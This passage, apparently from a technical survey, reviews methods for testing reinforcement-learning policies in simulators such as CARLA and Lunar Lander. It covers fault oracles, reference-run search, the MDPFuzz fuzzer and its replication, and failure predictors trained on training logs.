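Planners have two kinds of estimate. An optimistic bound is a cost that no plan can beat, while a pessimistic bound is a cost that some plan is known to achieve. Suppose the policy's plan costs 12. An optimistic bound of 5 doesn't prove that the policy did badly, because the best plan could still cost anything from 5 to 12. A known plan that costs 9 would prove it. Steinmetz and colleagues showed that, in general, bounds can confirm a fault only through a solution better than the policy's own, and that optimistic bounds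 don't help to confirm one. They can still show that a policy wasn't at fault. If a planner can prove that a state is a dead end, no policy could have succeeded from it.

One of their methods for finding a better solution would be easy to adapt to a simulator that can return to a saved state. It tries every sequence of up to two opening actions, then returns control to the policy. Highway has five actions, so there are 25 two-action openings. If any of them leads to a safe run, the original crash was avoidable. The method depends on the policy having gone wrong near the start, because changing the first two actions may not prevent a mistake forty steps later.

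Another method applies when every action can be undone, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. Every state is solvable because the player can return to the start, so any failure to reach the goal is the policy's fault. This method doesn't work for driving, because a collision can't be undone.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, combined planning with relaxation. In earlier work, a person had to decide what made a state easier. Eisenhut and colleagues compute this from a formal description of the problem, using a dominance function D(s, t) that satisfies

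D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

where h* is the cost of the cheapest plan from a state. If D(s, t) is 3, then t is cheaper to solve than s by at least 3. If it is −2, then t may be more expensive than s, but by no more than 2. Suppose D(s, t) is −2 and the policy's plan from s costs 10. The cheapest plan from t then costs at most 12, so a policy that spends 15 from t is at fault. The comparison works even though t may be the harder state, which the original method did not allow.

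The team also stored the best known cost for each state it had tested, so a low-cost run found late in testing can expose a fault in a state tested hours earlier. These methods found faults much faster than search did, and combined with search they beat every other method in almost all cases.

This approach requires an exact model of the problem. The experiments used deterministic planning tasks with a finite number of states, where a formal description lists what every action requires and changes. No such description exists for CARLA's traffic, so people testing driving policies still have to design relaxations by hand. In this work, any suboptimal plan is also a fault, so a delivery robot that takes a detour is at fault even if it arrives safely. *Gimitest* cites the success of both relaxation studies as a reason for including metamorphic testing in its tool. *Policy Comparison Oracles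 for Action Policy Testing*, by Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, still describes designing such oracles as a major challenge.

### Searching for a safe run

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) find a successful run before testing the policy. They worked with the video game Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs to the right, jumps over gaps and avoids enemies. Their program tries one action after another. When Mario dies, the program goes back one state and tries a different action. If every action from that state has failed, it goes back further. It stops when Mario completes the level, and the path that remains is the reference run.

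Their example has two actions, a and b. From s₁, the program tries a and explores four states, all of which lead to disaster. It returns to s₁, tries b and reaches s₆, and then s₇. From s₇, a again ends badly, but b reaches the goal. The reference run therefore passes through s₁, s₆ and s₇. At s₁ and s₇, one action leads to certain failure while another is still safe. Tappler and colleagues call these boundary states and start their safety tests from them.

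For each test, they replay the reference run up to a boundary state, let the policy play the next 40 steps, and record whether Mario dies. They repeat each test ten times. Some tests start a little before or after the boundary, but always on the reference run, because a failure from a position where death was unavoidable would reveal nothing about the policy.

The tested policies had different sets of available moves, and each was trained for 80,000 episodes. The policy that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests at boundary states, and the one with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The search had found the reference run using only the simplest policy's two moves, which every other policy could also make, so the 38% failure rate can't be blamed on a missing move. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on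 a cluster.

Randomness somewhat weakens the conclusion that the policy is at fault. Tappler and colleagues treat a state as lost only if every policy is certain to fail from it. A state from which the best policy fails 90% of the time therefore doesn't count as lost, but a failure there is little evidence that the tested policy is bad. A tester could also replay the rest of the reference run ten times and compare its failure rate with the policy's. Randomness also slows the search. If the rarest outcome of an action has a probability of 10%, the program must repeat every action 22 times in every state to have a 90% chance of seeing that outcome.

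A similar search in CARLA would take far more computation, because steering and acceleration vary continuously and each attempt needs a realistic simulation. Tappler and colleagues note that human demonstrations, when available, can replace the initial search. For driving, a recording of a person getting safely through the same traffic would work.

### What the better policy may know and do

All these methods compare the tested policy with a better one, actual or hypothetical. In the cases below, the better policy has an advantage that the tested policy lacks, or avoids a crash that someone else caused.

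Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van, hidden from the car's camera, and is about to run into the road. The simulator contains her position, so a policy with access to the full state would brake in time. Eniser et al. and Steinmetz et al. both define a policy as a function of the full state, so a crash here would count as avoidable under their definitions. A search that backtracks after each crash has a similar advantage, since it can end up braking for a child nobody could have seen.

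Even comparing two states doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose there is also a slow lorry ahead. The policy brakes for the lorry, and the child crosses safely. The tester then removes the lorry, which makes the road easier, but the policy keeps its speed and hits the child. The policy is at fault by this comparison, although it had no sign that the child was there.

Fixing the random events causes the same difficulty. Suppose a car must choose between two lanes with no time to brake, and another vehicle is equally likely to block either one. Every policy will crash half the time. But a tester who replays any of these crashes with the same random events will find that the other lane was clear, so every crash looks avoidable. Eniser and colleagues acknowledge that a fault under fixed random events need not be a true one, although in LunarLander 98% of those they found also appeared as faults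 when they estimated the probabilities.

A fairer comparison would allow only policies that receive the same observations as the tested one. That still doesn't clear the driver who hit the child, because a policy that slows down beside every parked van would have stopped in time with the same observations. It would also be slower on every street with parked vans, including those with no child. Whether the crash counts as a fault then depends on how much delay the developer will accept for safety, which can't be determined by a search.

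Whether a policy is at fault can also depend on the reaction time expected of it. A pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A policy that reacts in a tenth of a second covers 1.4 metres before it brakes. Decelerating at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 12 metres to stop, so it just avoids the pedestrian. A person who takes a full second to react travels almost 14 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at nearly full speed. By Pang and colleagues' definition, a policy that hits this pedestrian is at fault because an optimal policy would have stopped, but a regulator who requires only the standard of a careful human driver would not consider it at fault.

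The developer should at least make sure that the better policy could run on the real car. If the simulator pauses while the network computes, a policy can react faster in simulation than it could on the road. A search can also find a run that is safe only because an action came at exactly the right frame. The developer can check for this by delaying the run's actions by a few frames.

When another driver causes a crash, a policy may not be to blame even if it could have avoided the crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light might be able to escape a lorry approaching from behind by driving safely into the junction, but few people would blame it for staying where it was. Testers who control the surrounding traffic can also box a car in so that no policy could avoid a crash. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that searching for traffic that makes a policy fail makes sense only if the search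 is designed so that the failures are avoidable.

Whether a crash is the policy's fault can also depend on the starting state the tester chooses. Suppose a policy follows a lorry too closely for a minute, the lorry brakes hard, and the car runs into it. No policy could have stopped in time if the test started one second before the crash, but any policy that kept its distance would have been safe if it started a minute earlier. When a test starts mid-drive and the crash is unavoidable, the tester should therefore check whether the policy itself had driven the car into that position.

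## Searching for new behaviour: MDPFuzz and its replication

A good policy rarely fails from starting states drawn at random. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer by Pang and colleagues, explores a starting state further if it leads to a lower reward or to an episode unlike earlier ones. Favouring new kinds of episodes was the method's main new idea, and Pang and colleagues reported that it greatly increased the number of crashes found. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the work and found that the search usually did as well or better without this preference.

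### How the search runs

MDPFuzz treats the policy and the simulator as black boxes. From each episode it uses only the sequence of states and the cumulative reward.

The search draws on a pool of starting states, called seeds. Pang and colleagues filled the pool by sampling starting states at random for two hours. The program runs two episodes for each seed s, one from s itself and one from a copy with a small random change Δs. The two rewards give the seed's sensitivity:

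E(s) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

Here r is the reward from the original seed, r_Δ is the reward from the changed copy, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the change. If moving one car by half a metre changes the reward from 80 to 50, the sensitivity is 30/0.5 = 60. If the same move from another seed changes the reward from 80 to 79, the sensitivity is 2. A high value suggests that small changes near the seed can greatly alter what the policy does.

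The program then repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Choose a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. The seed with sensitivity 60 comes up 30 times as often as the one with 2.
2. Alter the seed at random, within the limits of what the environment allows.
3. Run an episode from the altered start.
4. If the episode ends in a crash, save the start as a result.
5. If it does not, add the altered start to the pool when its reward is lower than its parent's or when its episode is new. Measure its sensitivity, which takes another episode.

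The reward rule lets the search move towards danger in small steps, since each new seed only has to get a lower reward than its parent. But a driving policy also gets a low reward when it waits in traffic, so a search guided by reward alone could fill its pool with traffic jams. The novelty rule keeps other kinds of episode in the pool, in case one of them later leads to a crash.

Sensitivity is a rough guide because it comes from a single random change and counts a rise in reward as much as a fall. In a simulator with its own randomness, two runs from the same start can also have different rewards, and dividing that difference by a very small Δs makes a stable seed look highly sensitive.

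### Measuring how new an episode is

Ordinary software fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. A black-box policy has no code the fuzzer can track, so Pang and colleagues needed another measure of new behaviour. They chose one whose running time does not grow with the number of earlier episodes. For their reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA, with 17 numbers per state, it took a quarter of a second, whereas computing the distance from a new episode to every earlier one took about 5 seconds with 100 stored episodes and 157 seconds with 3,000.

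It estimates a probability density, a function with high values where earlier states are common and low values where they are rare. For an episode with the states s₀, s₁, …, s_{M−1}, the density is

p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), with t running from 0 to M − 2

The first term measures how common the starting state is. Each fraction measures how common it is for sₜ₊₁ to follow sₜ, by dividing the density of the two states as a pair by the density of sₜ alone. The formula can leave out everything before sₜ because, by the Markov property, the next state depends only on the present one. With 17 numbers per state, a density over a pair of states has only 34 dimensions, whereas a density over a sequence of a hundred states would have 1,700.

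To estimate these densities, Pang and colleagues use Gaussian mixture models. A mixture is a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions:

p(x) = φ₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K)

Component k has a weight φₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread Σₖ. A mixture describing the speeds of cars in a town, for example, might have one component near zero for waiting cars and another near 50 km/h. MDPFuzz uses one mixture for single states and another for pairs of consecutive states, each with ten components.

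The mixtures have to change as the search meets new episodes. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, goes through all the data again each time. Pang and colleagues replaced it with an incremental version, DynEM, which stores three running averages for each component. Let x be a new state or pair, and let wₖ be component k's density at x multiplied by its weight. The updates are

Aₖ ← γwₖ + (1 − γ)Aₖ

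Bₖ ← γwₖx + (1 − γ)Bₖ

Cₖ ← γwₖxxᵀ + (1 − γ)Cₖ

The three averages together determine the component's weight, centre and spread, so the program can discard the old episodes. The number γ controls how fast the averages change, and Pang and colleagues set it to 0.01.

An episode counts as new if its density is below a threshold τ, also 0.01. In Pang and colleagues' example, an episode has a density of 0.008, so the search adds its starting state to the pool and updates the mixtures with its states. The episode's density then rises to 0.048. Later episodes like it will also have densities of about 0.048, above the threshold, so the search will discard their starting states unless the reward fell.

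The running averages give less weight to older episodes as the search continues. Each update multiplies the stored values by 0.99, so the 100 updates from a 100-state episode reduce the contribution of everything earlier to about 37% of what it was (0.99¹⁰⁰), and three such episodes reduce it to about 5%. Behaviour from early in a long search may therefore count as new again later, even though the density is meant to compare each episode with all the earlier ones.

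### The original results

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of their five policies. The table gives the counts from a preprint of their paper. Its numbers of altered starting states differ slightly from the three-run averages given earlier for the same policies.

| Environment | Kind of policy | Altered starting states | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Reinforcement learning | 3,587 | 164 |
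| CARLA | Imitation | 3,160 | 89 |
| ACAS Xu | Supervised | 161,628 | 136 |
| Coop Navi | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 530,805 | 80 |
| BipedalWalker | Reinforcement learning | 6,695 | 129 |

The search found crashes in all five policies, but the number of episodes differs too much between policies to rank their safety by crash count. The evaluation had no random baseline of the same length as the search. The closest was two hours of random sampling for the reinforcement-learning driver, which produced one crash.

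To measure how much novelty helps, the team ran an ablation, testing MDPFuzz without its novelty criterion. This version, here called the reward-only fuzzer, chose and altered seeds in the same way but added a start to the pool only if its reward was lower than its parent's. Given the same initial seeds, it found far fewer crashes than MDPFuzz.

On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. After that, the reward-only fuzzer found almost nothing new and soon stopped, while the full version found another 37 crashes in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues say the reward-only fuzzer ran out of seeds, which is puzzling because no step in their published algorithm removes a seed from the pool.

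The team also plotted the range of states each version reached with the reinforcement-learning driver, and the full MDPFuzz covered a larger area. Similar plots for the other policies, on the supplementary web page *evaluation results*, come from one-hour runs. The plots are weak evidence that novelty helps to find crashes. They show the same mixtures that guided the search, and a search that keeps whatever is rare under those mixtures will naturally cover a larger area in the plots. A larger area may also contain no additional failures.

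### What the crashes were good for

After the search, Pang and colleagues compared the networks' neuron activations, the internal values a network computes on the way to its output. Activations from crash episodes formed groups clearly separate from those of normal episodes, while activations from randomly altered starts mostly overlapped with the normal ones. The team concluded that guided search reaches unusual network behaviour that random changes miss. But most randomly altered starts don't lead to a crash, so one would expect their activations to resemble those of normal episodes. A fairer comparison would be between crashes found by guided search and crashes found by random search.

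The separation may still be useful for giving warnings. The team built a detector that measures how far a state's activations are from the normal and abnormal groups. They used 6,000 activations, half of them abnormal, and set aside a fifth for testing. The area under the detector's receiver operating characteristic curve was above 0.78 for every policy. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

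Pang and colleagues also used the crashes to retrain the ACAS Xu networks, which cut the number of crashes from 139 to 29. They trained on 13,600 frames from crash episodes and as many from randomly sampled ones. On 3,000 random starting states that had not caused crashes, the average reward barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, which they took as evidence that the retraining had not harmed normal performance.

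A later experiment suggests caution on both points. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) retrained a BipedalWalker policy on crashes that MDPFuzz had found, then tested it again with several search methods. MDPFuzz found 19.5% fewer crashes than before retraining, and random testing found 10.7% fewer. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer that stops repetitive episodes early, found 105 crashes, up from 85. A policy retrained on crashes from one search method can therefore seem better when tested with that method but worse when tested with another.

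Kang and colleagues also ran the policy from 1,000 random starts before and after the repair. The failure rate fell from 1.6% to 1.3%, but the retraining had fixed about twelve failures and introduced about nine on starts the policy had previously handled. An average reward can easily hide new failures like these, so the ACAS Xu figures don't rule them out. A tester should count the starts that passed before the repair and fail after it.

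### Bugs in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb chose MDPFuzz for their replication partly because other researchers had begun to build on it and use it as a baseline. They reviewed the released code, found that it differed from the published method, and wrote to Pang and colleagues, who answered their questions.

The worst errors were in Coop Navi. Final states became starting states because the program filled the pool with references to the starting states instead of copies. When the simulator moved the agents during an episode, the stored starting state changed too.

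A second error partly hid the first. To measure sensitivity, the program computed a slightly changed starting state but never loaded it into the game. While the pool contained the wrong states, the two episodes it compared could still differ. Once Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the pool, the episodes were identical and every sensitivity was zero. The program then stopped with an error, so they had to fix both bugs together.

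In BipedalWalker, the check that an altered start differs from its parent had been disabled, and about 20% of the alterations changed nothing. Correcting this did not change the results.

The whole case for novelty depends on a comparison with the reward-only fuzzer, but the code included that fuzzer only for BipedalWalker. That version still computed the density of each episode, although it didn't use it. Pang and colleagues suggested recreating the missing versions the same way, by changing only the condition for keeping a seed. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used such versions. If so, the reward-only fuzzer spent much of its 12 hours on unnecessary calculations and found fewer crashes than it could have.

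The settings in the code also differed from those in the preprint:

| Setting | Preprint | Code for ACAS Xu | Code for BipedalWalker | Code for CARLA | Code for Coop Navi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per mixture, K | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Threshold, τ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Update rate, γ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Pang and colleagues confirmed that they had used the preprint's values in the evaluation and said they had changed the code afterwards for testing and debugging. They also confirmed that initial sampling had run for two hours, but did not explain why the released code took a fixed number of samples instead.

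Two other differences affected the density. The code capped each fraction in the formula at 1, as if densities were probabilities. It also updated one mixture with only the first state of each new episode, and the other with only 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues defended the second change as a good balance between speed and accuracy. They added that the mixtures aren't powerful enough to model long sequences, which could lead to overestimated densities. Using fewer states also means that earlier content loses weight more slowly. At γ = 0.01, it keeps about 90% of its weight after ten updates, compared with 37% after a hundred.

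### Running the repaired code

Mazouni and Gotlieb then tried to reproduce the original results with the released code, both unmodified and with the bugs fixed. They restored the confirmed settings, added proper reward-only versions that did not compute densities, and ran each experiment three times. Because CARLA ran slowly on their machine, they doubled its time to four hours of sampling and 24 hours of fuzzing.

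With the bugs fixed, the reward-only fuzzer found more failures than the full MDPFuzz in three of the four environments. In the fourth, CARLA, the full MDPFuzz found more, as in the original study. Mazouni and Gotlieb could reproduce the original Coop Navi result only with at least one of its bugs left in, and they concluded that the bugs were already present during the original evaluation.

Speed explains much of the reward-only fuzzer's advantage. Outside CARLA, it generally needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12. In CARLA, it needed 16 hours to match the full version's 24. The full version is slower because it computes densities and runs a second episode to measure the sensitivity of every start it keeps for novelty. If most episodes count as new under the density estimate, the full version may run almost twice as many episodes for the same number of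 altered starts.

Given more time, the search that uses novelty could make up for its slower speed if novelty led it to failures that the faster search kept missing. Both versions need to run the same number of tests to determine whether novelty improves the choice of tests.

### A new implementation and seven environments

Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore reimplemented both fuzzers from the published algorithm, leaving out the unpublished changes to the density formula and the updates. They added a random baseline and three environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi picks up and drops off passengers. Each method was allowed 5,000 tests, including the fuzzers' 1,000 initial samples. They repeated each run with five random seeds, or three for CARLA, and reported medians.

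Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments. The reward-only fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full version. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, but the difference was small in the other environments.

Both versions ran the same number of tests, so lost time cannot explain these gaps. A plausible cause is that the novelty rule adds many harmless starts to the pool. The search then uses part of its budget altering them and has fewer tests left for descendants of the low-reward seeds. Choosing seeds by sensitivity should reduce this effect, but a harmless start can also have high sensitivity. The size of the ACAS Xu gap is uncertain because the reward-only fuzzer's results varied widely across random seeds.

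The CARLA result is the opposite of the one from the repaired code, where the full version won. The two experiments used different density formulas, updates and budgets, and the simulator adds randomness that testers cannot fully control. Each experiment had only three runs, so it is hard to tell which of these factors changed the winner. Novelty guidance might help a driving test under some conditions, but the replication does not reliably show which ones.

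The re-implementation also showed that how much the method slows testing depends on the simulator. In every environment except CARLA, the full version took more than twice as long as the reward-only fuzzer and spent more time calculating densities than running the policy. In CARLA, episodes ran so slowly that the density calculations added relatively little to the total time. Pang and colleagues had noticed the same pattern when they sped up ACAS Xu and Coop Navi, whose simple physics allows a simulated second to pass in 6 and 24 milliseconds respectively. Density calculations then took up a larger share of the 12 hours.

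### The draw on Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander was the only environment where neither fuzzer beat random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb had fixed the landscape, so a test case was only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start. They suspected at first that failures were spread evenly over these forces, which would give a guided search no pattern to use.

The four million test runs described earlier disproved this. The failures clustered in certain regions, including one corner of the range of forces, so a search that moved towards those regions should have done better than random sampling. The team concluded that altering seeds this way has a limitation and left its cause for later work.

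The budget may partly explain this. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the 1,000 initial samples contain about five failures on average, so the fuzzers have little to start from. The algorithm also makes poor use of the failures it finds. When a start fails during the main search, the algorithm saves it but doesn't return it to the pool, so the search can explore the surrounding region only from the parent or another nearby seed. Adding some failing starts to the pool would be a simple experiment, though it would probably produce many near-copies of the same failure.

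Mazouni and Gotlieb also made two-dimensional maps of the failures found by the three methods. In four environments, including Lunar Lander, the methods found failures in similar places. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a wider spread of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular groups. Such maps can mislead, especially for CARLA, where each point reduces 406 numbers to two.

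### Why the threshold hardly matters

MDPFuzz has three settings that could explain its poor results: the threshold τ, the number of components K and the update rate γ. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for τ, which separates new episodes from familiar ones, and the number of failures found changed little. They had already noticed that most densities were either close to zero or very large, so few episodes fell near the threshold.

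The formula makes this likely. An episode of 100 states has 99 fractions, which the program multiplies together. Suppose, for illustration, that every fraction is 0.8. Ignoring the density of the starting state, the product is 0.8⁹⁹, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If every fraction is 1.2, the product is about 7 × 10⁷. With a threshold of either 0.01 or 1, the first episode counts as new and the second does not.

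The choice between those thresholds matters only if the product lies between 0.01 and 1. If the 99 fractions were equal, each would have to be between about 0.955 and 1. For a BipedalWalker episode of 300 states, the range shrinks to between about 0.985 and 1. Small errors in the mixtures can easily push an episode from one side of such a narrow range to the other. These errors don't reliably cancel, because the program fits the mixture for pairs separately from the mixture for single states, without forcing the two to agree.

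A density also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a state is a single position and the tester switches from metres to centimetres. The density of the starting state falls by a factor of 100, as does each of the 99 fractions, so the density of the whole episode falls by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ even though the behaviour is the same. A threshold of 0.01 therefore has no common meaning across environments unless testers rescale the states consistently.

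The unpublished change in the original code, which reduces every fraction above 1 to exactly 1, prevents enormous products, but it can also make the code treat an episode as new when the published formula would treat it as familiar. For example, if half of 98 fractions are 0.8 and half are 1.25, their product is 1, because each 0.8 cancels a 1.25. After the change, each 1.25 becomes 1, and the product falls to 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002. The altered code is therefore likely to keep more starts than the published method, which may be one reason the two implementations behaved differently in CARLA.

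Taking the logarithm of the density and dividing it by the number of fractions would give an average that doesn't explode or vanish as episodes get longer, which would make the threshold easier to choose. This change alone would not make unusual episodes more likely to lead to crashes.

For the other two settings, Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations, pairing five values of K from 6 to 14 with four values of γ. No combination was best everywhere, and most differences were small. Smaller values did slightly better in ACAS Xu, CARLA and Coop Navi. All four values of γ were higher than the original 0.01, so the mixtures forgot faster. At γ = 0.05, a single new episode of 100 states reduces the weight of earlier content to 0.6% of what it was. These results give good reason to doubt that a higher γ would fix the method, but Mazouni and Gotlieb did not try a much lower one, which would give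 the mixtures a longer memory.

### How far the replication reaches

Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the repaired code for at least as long as the original study, but the code retained its unpublished changes. In a second experiment, they used a new implementation that followed the published description, but stopped it after 5,000 tests. At the original study's pace on ACAS Xu, 5,000 tests take about 22 minutes. Pang and colleagues reported a benefit from novelty only after four hours, or roughly 54,000 tests, so the second experiment was too short to check that claim. The repaired code did run long enough, for 12 hours on ACAS Xu, and the reward-only fuzzer performed better.

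Even the new implementation differs slightly from the original description. In Pang and colleagues' pseudo-code, every low-density episode updates the mixtures, including one that ends in a crash. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's pseudo-code, only episodes whose starts join the pool update them, which excludes crashes and includes episodes kept only for their low reward. The difference is probably too small to explain the failure counts, but it affects which episodes receive a high density.

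Mazouni and Gotlieb acknowledge that other policies, environments or settings could have given different results, and that their knowledge of the original code may have influenced the new version. They advise against MDPFuzz's density model and recommend the reward-only fuzzer, but leave open whether another measure of novelty would work better. Researchers had already begun to abandon the density model. CureFuzz, for example, replaces it with a score based on curiosity.

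Later evidence supports the basic search. Kang and colleagues compared the methods by giving each one 12 hours and repeating every experiment five times. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. In BipedalWalker it found 11,945 on average, compared with 8,026 for random testing, although random testing ran about 85,000 more episodes. In CARLA it found 291 on average, compared with 157 for random testing, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 55% of the average. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, its lead was only about 2%.

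These numbers do not restore the case for novelty, because Kang and colleagues chose an "updated version" of MDPFuzz after citing the replication's finding that simpler fuzzing often works better. They describe its guidance as lightweight and based on sensitivity, which fits the reward-only fuzzer, but never state whether it used the mixtures. Mazouni and Gotlieb's PyPI package, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, can run with or without them, so anyone who reports a result for MDPFuzz now needs to say which version produced it.

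## Searching where failure is likely

MDPFuzz has to run an episode to determine whether a starting state is worth exploring. When one episode takes half an hour to simulate, a tester would rather know in advance which starting states are likely to lead to failure. Testers can look for clues in the policy's training, because even a policy that now fails rarely will have failed often while it was learning. They can also use their knowledge of the task, because people can often tell which versions of it are hard.

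### Learning from a weaker policy

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes to show with reasonable confidence that a policy's failure rate is below ε. A carmaker that can accept one crash in 100 million miles would have to drive at least 100 million miles to check.

The team wanted a network that estimates f(x), the probability that the policy fails from starting state x. The network learns from examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid, which has to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for as many episodes as it had trained would have produced two or three falls.

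They therefore used the failures of earlier versions of the policy. For each training episode, they recorded the starting state x, the outcome and a description θ of the policy at that time, such as how far training had progressed. The network learned to predict failure from x and θ. To test the finished policy, they drew a batch of random starting states, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the policy failed.

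This works only if old and new versions fail in similar places. In the ideal case,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g measures how dangerous the start is and h how weak the policy is. Suppose an early driving policy crashes on 50% of sharp bends and 5% of straight roads, and the final one on 0.5% and 0.05%. Bends are ten times as dangerous for both, and the early version reveals this with a hundredth of the episodes. An error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of the starts doesn't change.

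Real policies don't follow this formula exactly. A policy may learn to handle bends but develop a new weakness on straight roads. Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Even when the search works, it favours variants of failures that already happened in training, although testers most want to find new kinds.

The tests covered five policies on each of two tasks, a humanoid task and driving in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counts as a failure.

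| Task | Median episodes to first failure, random testing | Median episodes with the predictor | Saving in time, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 27-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 61-fold |

A simpler method reran the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, most recent first. It needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid, and for one policy none of the old failures recurred.

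### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search that picks dangerous starts cannot measure the failure rate directly. If 40 of 100 chosen starts lead to failure, the policy may still fail only once in a million ordinary episodes. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They draw random starts, accept each one for testing with probability √f(x), and weight each failure by 1/√f(x).

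Suppose 90% of starts are on open road, where the policy fails 1% of the time, and 10% are at junctions, where it fails 25% of the time. The square roots of these failure rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so the tester accepts one open-road start in ten and one junction start in two. Junctions now make up 36% of the tests. To compensate, a failure on open road counts five times as much as one at a junction, and the weighted average is 3.4%, the true rate.

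A poor predictor makes the method less efficient, but the estimate is still right on average provided that f is never zero where the policy can fail. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 driving episodes, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

These results support the premise better than the fast first failures do. A predictor that recognised one kind of failure and missed the others could still find a first failure in five episodes, but its estimates of the overall rate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes. The factor of three is a loose standard, though, because a predictor could miss half the failures and still meet it.

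### Scoring new starts with training failures

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, by Biagiola and Tonella, describes Indago, a tool that adds a search to the prediction. Indago trains a classifier on starting configurations from the training log and whether the policy failed on each. The search then repeatedly alters a configuration to raise the predicted probability of failure, and Indago runs the policy only on the final configuration. Indago needs the training log and a way to run the policy, but not access to the policy's network.

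The tool's three test tasks were parking a car among other parked cars, making a humanoid walk, and driving along tracks in the DonkeyCar simulator. A configuration has 24 numbers for parking, 47 for the humanoid and 24 for driving. An agent early in training acts almost at random and fails everywhere, so the team discarded the first 10% to 50% of the log, depending on the task.

Indago can choose its alterations by saliency, which measures how strongly each number in the configuration affects the prediction. If the car's initial heading matters most, the program changes the heading. Indago can search by hill climbing, which keeps the best of several altered copies, or with a genetic algorithm. Each method in the table produced 100 configurations, and the table shows the average number of failures over ten repetitions. In the humanoid and driving tasks, a configuration counted as a failure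 if the policy failed in more than five of ten runs.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best prediction from a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from training failures, with saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from training failures, with saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The second row represents Uesato and colleagues' method, but it uses Indago's classifier, which doesn't receive θ, so the comparison doesn't test their full approach. Rerunning training failures found 31 failures in Parking, more than either search, but only 1 in Humanoid and 13 in Driving.

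Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing to the genetic algorithm because it found more varied failures. When they resumed training on the failing configurations, the policies learned to handle them, so the failures were avoidable. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making variety among the inputs a second goal of the search.

The classifiers were weak. In Parking, 24% of the configurations that the classifier marked as failures had failed in training, and it caught 17% of all the failures in the test data. The figures were 25% and 12% for Driving, and 62% and 48% for Humanoid. Even 24% is useful, because only about 3% of the Parking episodes in the last 70% of training were failures. The team deliberately favored few false alarms over catching every failure, which suits a search. But the Driving classifier missed 88% of the failures, so a low score doesn't show that a track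 is safe.

### When old failures no longer fail

Those percentages compare predictions with what happened during training, and the finished policy may behave differently. *DreamTest* reports rerunning 4,547 Parking configurations with the final policy. In the rerun, 71 of the recorded failures passed and 20 of the recorded passes failed. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, which implies a drop from about 116 failures to about 65.

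Roughly 39% of the starts with a recorded failure failed again, compared with under 0.5% of those with a recorded pass, so a recorded failure was still a strong warning. However, about three in ten of the current failures came from starts that had once passed. Some starts may have changed outcome by chance, because policies act partly at random during training to explore.

Biagiola and Tonella made the search harder by training policies in easier conditions, such as a car park with no parked cars, so that few of the training failures would recur. Rerunning those failures then found at most one or two. Indago's classifier, starting its search from random configurations, found 3 failures in each task. A variant that learned how close each episode had come to failure found 3 in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving.

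Near misses can therefore guide a search after failures have become rare, if the tester has a good measure of how close a run came to failing. For driving, the team used the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. For parking, they used episode length, which brought no improvement, probably because a long episode may only mean that the parking space was far away.

*DreamTest* uses the record of every step, which Indago ignores. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, the policy's next action, and whether the episode will end and in failure. From a new configuration, the model generates several imagined episodes. The score of each is

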